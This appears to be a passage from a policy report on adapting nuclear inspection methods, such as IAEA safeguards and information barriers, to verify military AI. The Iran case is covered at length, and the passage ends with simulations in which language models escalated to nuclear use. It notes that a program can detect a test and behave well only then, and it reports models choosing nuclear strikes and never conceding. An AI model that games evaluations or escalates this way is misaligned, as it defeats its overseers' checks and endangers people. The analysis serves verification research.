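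The inspectors left in December 1998, ahead of American and British bombing, because UNSCOM was withdrawing and they depended on it for logistics. After that, the Agency could make only ordinary safeguards visits to check sealed stocks of uranium. Mohamed ElBaradei, by then the IAEA's Director General, said these visits could not provide the assurances the Council wanted. The Agency's legal rights in Iraq were far broader under the Council's mandate than under ordinary safeguards.

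Inspections resumed in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, ElBaradei told the Council that there was no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies still invaded that month. Baute (2004), in *Timeline IRAQ*, says that inspections worked and "have no substitute". He headed the Agency's Iraq office, so he had an interest in saying this, but the American-led search after the invasion also found no revived nuclear programme. He lists four conditions for success: a technically strong team, political independence, support from member states, and an inspected state that does what the inspectors ask. The third condition was not met in 2003, because the most important governments did not act on the inspectors' correct finding.

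The failure before 1991 had a more lasting effect, leading to the additional protocol of 1997. Governments accepted stronger inspection only after a serious deception, and they took six years to agree on the text.

### South Africa from 1993

South Africa built its bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, when it was outside the NPT, so it broke no promise to the Agency. It dismantled them in secret, joined the treaty in July 1991 and signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement that September. Four days later the General Conference asked for a check on whether South Africa had declared all its nuclear material and facilities. The declaration included a large stock of highly enriched uranium but no explanation for it, and the agreement did not require one.

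Inspectors compared the declaration with operating records from the time and took their own measurements. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the Agency reported "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium-235 balances of two enrichment plants in September 1992 but did not mention weapons. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme on 24 March 1993. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), who worked on the inspections, write in the *IAEA Bulletin* that the Agency then added weapons experts to the team and widened its task to include the former weapons programme.

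The only legal basis for the weapons work was South Africa's invitation. The government offered access to any place connected with the former programme, and to other places case by case. But inspectors could not ask who had supplied the programme from abroad, because this might have exposed people to prosecution for breaking sanctions, and they could not examine the aircraft or missiles that might have carried the bombs. Kelley, who did the weapons assessment, considers these limits reasonable and says they did not prevent a conclusion.

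His own part took only about 30 person-days in the field, while reconciling the uranium figures took hundreds. By September 1993 the Agency could say that the amount of highly enriched uranium the pilot plant might have made was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared. Counts of the bombs differ. Kelley gives seven devices, while a nuclear official in VCDNP's *Understanding South Africa's Past Nuclear Weapons Programme* gives six and a half, presumably because the last was unfinished.

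The main difficulty was that South Africa had destroyed the weapons and most of the records before inspectors arrived. But the uranium still existed, so they could weigh it, analyse it and assess whether the enrichment plants could have produced more. If a government deleted a military AI model and then invited inspectors to confirm the deletion, the inspectors would have no comparable material to measure. They could interview the developers and read any remaining logs, but they would struggle to rule out a hidden copy, which would fit on a small drive.

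South Africa also offered up its missile programme at about the same time. American personnel, rather than the IAEA, took on that job under a bilateral arrangement, because no international inspectorate for missiles existed. A country that wanted to prove it had given up some kind of military AI would be in the same position today, and would probably have to ask a trusted government to check.

Although South Africa cooperated well, the Agency did not conclude until 2010 that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use. Kelley reports that the IAEA also lost its files on the day-to-day inspections in the late 1990s and shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008. This record is a reason to doubt that the Agency has a tested disarmament procedure ready to apply to another field.

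### The Trilateral Initiative, 1996 to 2002

Unlike Iraq and South Africa at the time of their inspections, the United States and Russia still had weapon designs worth protecting. Between 1996 and 2002 they worked with the IAEA on a system for verifying plutonium and highly enriched uranium that they no longer needed for weapons. The material included parts of warheads whose shape and composition were secret. Thomas Shea ran the Agency's office for the project throughout.

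Shea (2001) explains in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the two countries would have chosen what to submit but could not have taken it back. Their existing voluntary-offer agreements were unsuitable because they allowed withdrawal and let the Agency inspect only if it had the money. They also assumed that a state would declare the properties of its material and let inspectors measure them freely. Doing this for warhead parts would have broken national secrecy laws and the NPT's ban on helping other countries to make nuclear weapons. The lawyers therefore began drafting a new model agreement, which had reached its ninth draft by late 2001.

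The technical team found that every method that could identify plutonium would also reveal something secret about the weapon if inspectors saw the raw data. So the team decided to let the instrument collect the sensitive data but hide it from the inspectors. Under this arrangement, called an information barrier, the instrument compares its measurements with agreed, unclassified limits and displays only whether the object passes.

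Two detectors are inside the barrier. One records gamma rays, whose energies show that plutonium is present and the proportions of its isotopes. Weapon plutonium is mostly plutonium-239, and the agreed test required at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. The other detector counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split on their own and release several neutrons at once, so the number of these bursts indicates how much plutonium-240 the object contains. The computer combines the two results to calculate the total mass of plutonium.

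Suppose the neutron measurement indicates 0.2 kg of plutonium-240, and the gamma-ray measurement indicates 15 times as much plutonium-239. The object then contains about 3.2 kg of plutonium. If the parties have agreed on a minimum of 2 kg for that facility, the display shows passes for presence, composition and mass. The inspector learns that the container holds at least 2 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, but doesn't learn the plutonium's exact mass or shape.

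The host fears that such a machine will leak secrets, so the host's own country builds it and its security officials certify it. The inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to pass anything. To authenticate it, they would test it with reference samples of plutonium, including some that should fail, and a watchdog circuit would shut it down if anyone opened it. Shea called authentication "the most challenging IAEA task". It is difficult because inspectors have to trust a machine that the inspected country built and whose readings they are not allowed to see.

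The scheme was also limited in what it would verify. *The Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2008) lists four levels of verification that the parties considered, from checking only unclassified material to following warheads from the moment they came off their missiles. They chose the second, at which the Agency accepts secret objects without trying to establish that they are warheads or warhead parts. A country could therefore have submitted plutonium that had never been in a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* argues that some doubt is unavoidable here, since nobody can prove that a warhead is real without opening it and revealing the design.

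The parties also tolerated larger losses than ordinary safeguards allow. They based their sampling on the idea that losing about 1% of the monitored stock could matter strategically. In a separate 2000 agreement, each country promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapon plutonium, most of which Shea expected to come under the Initiative. One per cent of 34 tonnes is 340 kg, or more than 40 significant quantities. That margin makes some sense for a country that keeps thousands of warheads, though it would be absurd for one without nuclear weapons.

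Russia and the United States were close to agreeing on the model text in November 2001. But the 2000 plutonium agreement had already drawn political attention away. Different American officials had negotiated that agreement, and they did not tell the IAEA until they were nearly done. The new Bush administration did not support the package of disarmament steps that included the Initiative, and President Putin's government was less enthusiastic about it than its predecessor. In September 2002 the parties declared the project a success and closed it. Neither country has signed an agreement to use it.

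Shea blames politics for this, and quotes the working group's final finding that no technical problem stood in the way. Kelley is more doubtful. He writes that Russia and the United States might have accepted small loopholes between themselves, but that officials judged the risk of leaks to inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons too high. The two accounts are partly compatible. The working group had solved the measurement problem in principle, but in late 2001 it was still arranging contracts for the first full instrument for a specific facility, and no inspector ever used one routinely. Nobody knows whether the two countries' security services would have allowed such an instrument into a real weapons store.

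Rockwood and Shea (2015) argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement could still serve as the basis for new ones. They may be right, but the two governments have not used it in more than 20 years. A working information barrier for AI would be a considerable achievement, but it could easily go unused too.

### Naval reactors

The NPT bans nuclear explosives for states without nuclear weapons, but it does not ban nuclear-powered submarines. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty permits, which in practice means naval reactors.

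The state must first tell the Agency and confirm that it will not use the material for explosives or break any promise to keep it in peaceful use. The state and the Agency then make an arrangement that specifies, as far as possible, how long or in what circumstances safeguards will not apply. The state must keep the Agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The Agency must agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only timing, procedures and reporting. The Agency does not approve the military activity or receive secret information about it.

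No state has yet completed such an arrangement. Canada considered nuclear submarines in the 1980s but dropped the idea. Australia and Brazil have gone further, and their cases pose different problems for the Agency.

Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. Its partners will supply the reactors as sealed units containing highly enriched uranium, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel for the programme. Inspectors could check a sealed unit when it arrives and again when the submarine retires decades later, but not easily in between. China has objected strongly to the project. Brazil is building its own submarine and makes its own fuel from low-enriched uranium, so the Agency has a whole chain of plants to monitor. Brazil also shares its safeguards agreement with Argentina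 and the two countries' joint inspection agency. Brazil began talks with the IAEA in 2022 and Australia in 2023. Neither set of talks had finished by mid-2025, and the Board of Governors will want to consider any text they produce.

Paragraph 14 is the only part of the standard agreement that deals with a military use everyone accepts as legal, and it keeps the Agency out of that use. A similar rule for AI might require an army to report how many advanced chips it has taken from a monitored civilian data centre and to return them to monitoring later. The number would be useful to know, and governments might just about accept the rule. Inspectors would still learn nothing about what the army did with the chips, which, unlike uranium in a sealed reactor, could be used for almost any computing task in the meantime.

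### The legal routes to a new task

Kelley warns that the Agency can inspect only with a mandate from the Security Council or an invitation from a state. In the longer term, governments could also write a new treaty or amend the Statute. These routes differ considerably in how much of AI they could cover.

| Route | Precedent | Could it reach AI with no nuclear connection? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
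| Security Council mandate | Iraq, 1991 | Yes, though the Council would more naturally use another body | The veto |
| Request by states under the Statute | South Africa; the Trilateral Initiative's draft agreements | Very doubtful | The Statute confines the Agency to atomic energy |
| Separate treaty | The NPT | Yes for the states that join, though the Agency may lack the power to carry it out | The major military powers have to join |
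| Statute amendment | Changes to the Board's membership | Yes | Two-thirds of all members have to accept it |

The Security Council has the most power. It could order a defeated or isolated state to open its military AI projects to inspection, without having to prove a link with nuclear weapons. It is less certain that the Agency's own Statute would allow it to accept such a job. The Council avoided that question in 1991 by creating UNSCOM to handle everything that was not nuclear, and it would probably do the same for AI. It could never use this route against the United States, China or Russia, which have the most important systems, because each has a veto.

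A request under the Statute is by far the easiest to arrange, since it needs only a willing state and the Board's approval. It could plausibly cover AI that controls an enrichment plant or tracks the plutonium in a store. Past visits suggest some flexibility. After Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, it let inspectors into missile factories on the basis of a conversation. But the inspectors went to find out whether the factories could help to build a nuclear bomb. Certifying a state's drone software would serve an entirely different purpose, and other members could reasonably refuse to pay for it.

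A treaty could define a new commitment on AI precisely and name the IAEA as its verifier, much as the NPT did for nuclear material. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, also assigns verification work to the Agency, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Shea, in *On Creating the TPNW Verification System*, expects access to military installations to be among the hardest parts of verification. The parties to an AI treaty could not expand the Agency's legal powers on their own, so its Statute might have to change too. Setting up a new organisation, as governments did for chemical weapons in the 1990s, would probably be simpler.

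An amendment would settle the legal question, but judging by past amendments, it would take a very long time. Two-thirds of the roughly 180 members, or about 120 countries, would each have to accept the text through their own constitutional procedures. The Conference approved two amendments in 1999, one to enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43 and one to let the Agency budget for two years at a time. A quarter of a century later, neither had enough acceptances. The last amendment to take effect, in 1989, only added a Board seat for the most advanced nuclear states. Since members have been this slow to approve a change to the budget cycle, they are unlikely to agree quickly to inspections of one another's armies.

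The IAEA's work could therefore legally extend to AI with no nuclear connection, but this would require either Security Council action or years of negotiation. In both cases, governments would have little reason to choose the IAEA over a body designed for the purpose.

### Could an information barrier work for a secret AI system?

Suppose two nuclear-armed states have a treaty, and each wants to check that the other's missile-warning program rarely raises a false alarm. Neither will let the other see how its own program works, which makes this similar to the plutonium problem. The inspectors could put each program in a sealed computer, run it on recordings from days when nobody launched anything, and have the computer display only whether the number of false alarms stayed below an agreed limit.

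Something like this could probably be built. The inspectors could check the sealed computer with reference programs, some good and some deliberately bad, as they would have used reference plutonium. They could then compare hashes to check whether the installed copy is the program they tested.

The display would have to show very little. If plutonium inspectors could change the mass limit between tests, ten pass-or-fail results would narrow the mass to about a thousandth of the original range (2^10 = 1,024). This is why the Trilateral parties wanted to fix their limits in advance. The danger is greater with AI. An inspector who saw whether a tank-recognition program got each picture right would soon learn which kinds of camouflage fool it. The barrier should therefore give one result for the whole batch and block repeated tests on slightly different batches.

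Choosing the test recordings is harder than hiding the answers. If the host sees the recordings beforehand, it can tune the program to pass, but if it doesn't, it will suspect the inspectors of including examples that probe for weaknesses. The two sides could build a large pool of recordings together and have a machine draw from it at random, but a realistic pool would reveal what each country's satellites and radars can detect.

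Showing that a program rarely raises false alarms would also take a very large number of tests. If it raises none in 3,000 independent tests, inspectors can be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000. But a program that makes an assessment every minute could still raise more than one false alarm a day at that rate. To show that it would average less than one a year, inspectors would need about 1.6 million tests without an error, and the tests would have to resemble the unusual conditions in which such programs tend to fail. Plutonium inspectors do not have this problem, because unusual conditions do not change the metal's composition.

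Authentication would also be more difficult because a program, unlike plutonium, can be written to detect a test. It can check the date, the hardware or some hidden pattern in the data and behave well only during the test. The inspectors could try to make the sealed computer look exactly like the real one, but they would need to know a lot about the real one.

Even with a perfect barrier, inspectors would learn only about the program they were given. The three plutonium tests don't show what may be in the next building. Similarly, a sealed computer could confirm that the declared program waits for a human command, but it could not rule out another program that doesn't.

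Someone would also have to look after the equipment and the secrets around it. When Libya handed over drawings of a nuclear weapon, the IAEA refused to keep them because it had no secure way to store them, so they went to the United States and Britain. Kelley notes that the Agency's staff have no formal security clearance. Two military powers that wanted to use a barrier for AI might prefer to run it themselves, with inspectors they had each vetted, and at most invite the Agency to witness the result.

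## Iran since 2025 and the limits of inspection

Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors worked in Iran almost every day. Since then they have not entered the country's main enrichment plants, and they do not know where its most sensitive uranium is. Iran is still a member of the NPT and its comprehensive safeguards agreement is still in force, so the Agency lost its access without losing its legal rights. That should worry anyone planning to inspect military AI more than anything else about the case.

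### From the strikes to the Security Council

On 12 June 2025 the Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Iran had failed to explain during years of investigation (Al-Monitor, 2026). The same day, Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. The United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The Agency stopped inspecting when the attacks began, and by the end of the month Rafael Grossi had withdrawn all his inspectors for their safety, according to his report to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026).

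On 2 July Iran's president approved a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. Grossi (2025) replied in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that a national law cannot create obligations for the IAEA. He nevertheless negotiated new procedures and signed them with Iran's foreign minister in Cairo on 9 September. Inspectors then visited several undamaged sites, but the agreement lasted only until 20 November, when the Board passed another resolution on Iran and Iran declared the Cairo text void. By late February 2026 Iran had admitted inspectors at least once to every undamaged facility except a power station in early construction. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records that Iran had not let them into any of the bombed facilities.

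Grossi advised on verification at indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran and again hit nuclear sites. The Agency stopped work for a second time. Heavy fighting wound down in April, and in June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Inspections were about to resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), but the bombed sites stayed closed.

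On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. It was the first referral of Iran in 20 years, according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported, but he did not get it.

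In his next report, dated 13 November, he said that Iran had allowed two visits to the Bushehr nuclear power station in three months and had provided no information on its other declared facilities (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). Iran held that talks on restarting inspections could not resume while the US president was threatening further attacks (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). At the Board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the Agency could not demand inspections of sites under threat while refusing to condemn the strikes on them.

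### How much uranium nobody can check

The Agency estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the rest is an estimate based partly on the plants' operating records.

A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The verified and estimated stocks are therefore each a little over ten significant quantities. This matches Grossi's figure of as many as ten bombs, cited in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025).

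The division slightly overstates what Iran could make if it first enriched the uranium to 90%, the usual level for weapons, because some uranium-235 would end up in the waste. If the waste still contained 20% uranium-235, each significant quantity would take about 49 kg of the stock, which would be enough for nine. Iran would also need working centrifuges and a way to turn the gas into metal. Grossi has said that the figure of ten does not mean Iran has a weapon.

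The whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium are unknown. Most of it is far from weapons grade, but 184.1 kg is enriched up to 20%, which adds about one and a half significant quantities.

Many people believe the uranium enriched to 60% is still in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 commercial satellite images showed the Agency regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance, and it asked to inspect. Iran refused, so nobody outside the country could tell whether the vehicles were carrying uranium, clearing rubble or doing something else.

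### Continuity of knowledge

Between visits, inspectors rely on seals, cameras and the state's own reports to keep their last measurements valid. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". It says it has lost that continuity for all the declared material at the bombed Iranian sites.

At the end of July 2025, the Agency reminded Iran that a check on the highly enriched uranium was already overdue under the Agency's one-month detection goal. By the end of November 2026, inspectors had been unable to check the stock for more than 17 months.

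Going back and weighing the uranium would not fully resolve the uncertainty about Iran's stockpile, because the bombing has given Iran a plausible innocent explanation for almost any shortfall. Suppose inspectors entered the tunnels and found 400 kg. The missing 41 kg would be about one significant quantity. Iran could say that it was buried under another site or had escaped as gas during the bombing, and this might be true. Inspectors could test the rubble for uranium, but they would struggle to show how many kilograms had been lost there.

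Finding all 440.9 kg would be much better news, but it would not show that Iran had made no more in the meantime. The Agency has never visited the new Isfahan plant and does not know exactly where it is. Iran stopped applying its additional protocol in February 2021, more than four years before the first bombs fell, and the Agency has been unable to monitor the workshops that make centrifuges since then. It therefore does not know how many centrifuges Iran has.

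Inspectors can reconstruct some of the history from operating records, interviews and samples. They did this in South Africa, where the government cooperated, but the Agency still did not reach its full conclusion until 2010. A reconstruction also depends on records that the inspected state has had time to alter.

A gap like this would damage an AI agreement even more. In the earlier example, a developer using a data centre with 100,000 chips could complete a forbidden training run in 29 days. Inspectors locked out for a month might return to find every chip in place and the finished model already copied elsewhere. Meters that kept recording during the inspectors' absence would help, as long as the state left them switched on.

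### Syria and North Korea

Syria is a more encouraging case, though a slow one. Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in 2007, and for nearly two decades the Agency could not settle its questions about what the Syrian government had been doing. In 2024 inspectors took environmental samples at three Syrian sites, one of which had a significant number of processed natural uranium particles. Opposition forces overthrew Bashar al-Assad that December, and in June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, agreed to cooperate. The Agency then took more samples and planned a visit to Dair Alzour to examine documents and talk to people who had worked on the programme.

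In September 2026 Grossi reported that Assad's government had been building a reactor configured to produce material usable in weapons, according to Business Standard. He credited Syria's transparency and cooperation for resolving the outstanding issues, according to Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*. The new government had little reason to protect its predecessor's secrets. The answer could help clear Syria's record, but it came too late to serve as a warning.

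The Agency has no access to North Korea and monitors its nuclear programme from outside. In September 2025, Grossi reported that a steam plant serving the plutonium separation laboratory at Yongbyon had been running almost continuously, which suggested that the laboratory was processing used fuel. He also reported that a new building nearby had dimensions and features similar to those of a known enrichment plant. The Agency can describe the direction of the programme from such clues, but it cannot measure the nuclear material or verify how it is used.

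Most military AI would give outside observers less evidence. Satellites might detect a very large data centre from its construction and cooling equipment, but they could not detect that an army had changed the software in a command post.

### What would a further task cost?

Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. That averages a little over two visits per location. Iran accounted for far more than an average country's share because inspectors were there almost daily.

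Governments have not always guaranteed the money for the Agency's extra work. In August 2015 the Board authorised it to monitor the Iran nuclear deal "subject to the availability of funds" (IAEA, 2025). The Agency also took on work at nuclear sites in Ukraine at short notice, and since September 2022 it has sent staff to four power stations and Chornobyl. By September 2025 it had sent 176 staff on 217 missions there, and Grossi was asking donors for some €22 million to keep the wider programme of assistance going through 2026.

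By a rough estimate, an AI inspectorate that visited 100 data centres once a month would need 180 inspectors, a large number beside the few hundred the IAEA employs for the whole world. It would make 1,200 visits a year, equal to a little under 40% of the field activities the IAEA carried out in 2024. The estimate assumes that each visit would take three inspectors five days, for a total of 18,000 person-days a year, and that each inspector would spend 100 days a year in the field. At an assumed €250,000 each for pay, travel and support, the inspectors would cost €45 million a year, before any laboratories or special equipment.

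The leading military powers could easily afford that. Recruiting inspectors would probably be harder, because people who can detect tampering with an AI chip have well-paid alternatives, and many work for the companies they would be inspecting.

### Did inspection fail?

One reading of the Iranian case is that inspection fails once a state or its enemies choose force. Air strikes twice forced the Agency to leave. The Business Times points out that military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. The first bombing began the day after the Board found Iran in non-compliance, but this does not show that the finding caused it, since both attackers had their own intelligence services and a long-standing quarrel with Iran. Another government might still conclude that admitting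 inspectors had not protected Iran and may have helped its enemies make the case for attacking.

Inspectors also have trouble proving that they are not spies. In November 2026 the US State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran said this could tempt IAEA staff to gather intelligence for Washington, and Grossi had to write to reassure Iran about confidentiality. This matters for AI because researchers see whistleblowers as one of the few verification tools that would be ready soon. If engineers are offered rewards for reporting hidden projects, their government may use the offer as an excuse to keep inspectors away from them.

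The other reading is that the Agency did its job by detecting and reporting the problem, while enforcement belonged to others. The four Western powers took this view when they introduced the referral, saying of Grossi and his staff, "They have done their job – it’s time that the Board do the same" (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). The inspectors had found the unexplained uranium traces, and before the strikes they had verified all but 8 kg of the estimated stock of 60% enriched uranium. The Board then took 15 months to refer its finding to the UN in New York, although the Statute requires it to report non-compliance. The four governments say the Board repeatedly delayed to give Iran time to change course.

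The referral is unlikely to lead to new sanctions, because Russia and China can veto them. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called it "an exercise in futility", according to AFP. Six Security Council resolutions on Iran had already come back into force in September 2025, though Iran denies that they are valid. They have not led Iran to reopen the bombed sites to inspectors.

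The second reading is fairer to the inspectors, but it doesn't cover the period since June 2025. Inspectors can detect a past breach without knowing where the uranium is now. Grossi reported that the Agency had been unable to carry out its safeguards responsibilities at any declared site except Bushehr. In its resolution of 10 June, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board noted that the Agency could draw no conclusion about Iran's previously declared material for 2025. The Agency's totals for that year cover 181 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements, and Iran is the one missing.

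Responsibility for the lost access is also shared. The attacks drove the inspectors out, and the IAEA's General Conference had declared long before that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. Iran has kept the inspectors out since. Farrey (2026), speaking for the four Western governments in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, argues that no technical or nuclear safety reason now prevents their return. Iran replies that it is still under threat. That is a serious practical worry, but the Agency holds that a threat does not suspend a safeguards agreement. Grossi has suggested gradual steps towards normal inspections, which would at least let both sides test whether access is safe.

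### If the offender has a veto

If the first reading is right, an AI inspectorate would probably face different dangers in different countries. Nobody is likely to bomb an American or Chinese data centre to enforce an inspection agreement, since both countries have nuclear weapons, but either could stop issuing visas to inspectors. Smaller countries would have more reason to fear an attack. A register of their data centres, with locations and power supplies, would be useful to an enemy air force, and an adverse finding could help justify a war. They might ask for a treaty clause forbidding attacks on inspected sites, but the General Conference's resolutions against such attacks did not protect Iran's sites.

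The second reading allows a more modest design, in which inspectors report a breach and the other parties decide how to respond. If the offender were a permanent member of the Security Council, the others could not expect the Council to act. But they could stop observing the limits themselves or refuse to sell the offender chips. Between the United States and China, the prospect of the other side abandoning the limits might deter a breach, because each would accept limits mainly to restrain the other.

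That threat works only if the report arrives before the offender has gained much. An AI agreement could not wait the 15 months that the Board took, so inspectors should probably send their findings to every party at once, without a vote. This would leave less time for quiet diplomacy, and a false alarm could bring down the whole agreement. As a compromise, inspectors could circulate the evidence immediately, but the accused state would have a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to explain it before other parties could suspend their own commitments.

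A clear advantage of majority voting is that Russia and China could not block the Board's referral of Iran. But they accept being outvoted on a Board that has no power to inspect their arsenals. They and the United States would be far less willing to accept being outvoted on a board that could rule on their own military software.

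## AI in nuclear command and control

Governments probably guard their nuclear command systems more closely than any other military software. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed some promise to keep people in control of nuclear use, but none is legally binding or includes a way to verify compliance. The promises also don't rule out software that misleads the person who gives the order.

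### From the sensor to the order

A country that wants to launch its land-based missiles before an incoming attack destroys them has perhaps half an hour between the enemy's launch and the first explosions, or less if the missiles come from a nearby submarine. In that time its officers have to detect the attack, judge whether it is real, brief the leader and pass on an order. A paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), describes possible uses for AI from early warning to the delivery of the weapon. How much armed forces will adopt AI for these purposes is still debated.

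Early-warning satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars pick up the missiles some minutes later. An AI program could compare these signals with earlier launches and estimate whether they come from an attack, a space rocket or a fault. But developers have little data to train it on because nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so they would have to rely on test flights and simulations. Tariq Rauf, the former IAEA official, warns in an interview carried by Global Issues that an enemy might also feed false information into the sensors.

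Intelligence analysts look for other signs of an attack, such as submarines leaving port or mobile launchers moving out of their garages. AI could search far more images and intercepted messages for these signs than people can. Su and colleagues report that in 2024 the Chinese army adapted a public language model from the American company Meta for intelligence analysis and decision support. They do not link this tool to China's nuclear forces, but a similar one could summarise the evidence for a leader in a nuclear crisis.

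Officers then give the leader a set of options, most of them prepared in advance. A program could rank the options, estimate casualties and predict the enemy's response. A leader with only a few minutes will probably choose from the list, so whatever produces it has a lot of influence.

A launch order travels to missile crews, who check that it is genuine. AI could route the message around damaged links or detect intruders in the network. Attackers could also target the AI itself, and Rauf fears that they could blind or mislead it without anyone noticing until it was too late.

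Su and colleagues describe how AI could also help with targeting, by improving both the tracking of mobile nuclear launchers and the guidance of the long-range conventional weapons that might destroy them. A country that expects to lose its launchers this way has a reason to use them early in a crisis, even if no nuclear command system contains any AI.

### How a machine's error can pass through a person

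In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty correctly judged it a false alarm. Rauf worries that AI could cut the time for such a correction from minutes to seconds.

Faster analysis could also give people more time. Suppose incoming missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, officers need 10 minutes to assess the warning, and crews need another 10 to receive the order and launch. That leaves the leader 10 minutes to decide. If an AI program halves the assessment time, the leader has 15. But a government could use the time saved to act sooner, for example by allowing a launch before radar has confirmed the satellite warning. Whether AI gives leaders more or less time to decide therefore depends on the launch procedure.

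People may also rely too much on a program that is nearly always right, so a more accurate program could make the whole system more dangerous. In a hypothetical example, an old warning program raises ten false alarms a year and officers catch 99% of them, so one false warning reaches the leader every ten years on average. A better program raises only one false alarm a year, but officers have grown to trust it and catch only 80%, so a false warning reaches the leader every five years. Su and colleagues also mention the opposite problem, in which operators trust a system too little and disregard a correct output.

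AI could also weaken the protection that comes from having two kinds of sensor. If satellites and radars each wrongly indicate an attack in one assessment out of 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together once in a million assessments. If the same AI program interprets both sets of signals, and a tenth of the false alarms from each sensor now occur in both at once, both will be wrong together about once in 10,000 assessments, or 100 times as often. The officer would still see two sensors that appear to confirm each other.

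### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers cannot observe AI in a real nuclear crisis, so some have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind. In each simulation, one model controlled eight countries that interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day, the countries chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences. They tested five models in three opening scenarios and ran ten simulations of each combination.

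GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. For GPT-3.5, nuclear strikes made up between 0.13% and 0.21% of actions, depending on the scenario. Each simulation contained hundreds of actions, so this amounted to roughly one nuclear strike per simulated fortnight. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose nuclear strikes for about 7% of its actions. Rivera and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and warn that the results depend partly on how they worded the instructions. All five models tested are now long out of date.

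Newer models readily used nuclear weapons in *AI Arms and Influence*, a 2026 study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, modelled loosely on the Cold War, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

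In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in limited strikes short of all-out war. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack. The table shows how often each model reached these levels.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
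| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models reached all-out war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when simulated accidents raised its already extreme choices to the top of the scale.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17% of its games without one. A developer who had tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it cautious. Each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate their effects. Still, real nuclear decisions have very short deadlines, so this is probably his most useful result for anyone testing a military system.

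No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming". The rules of the game explain at least some of this. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a side that gained enough territory won. A player that made concessions would normally have lost territory. But the models differed in how far they would go to win, even under the same rules. GPT-5.2 mostly held back in the open-ended games, and it lost every one it played against another company's model.

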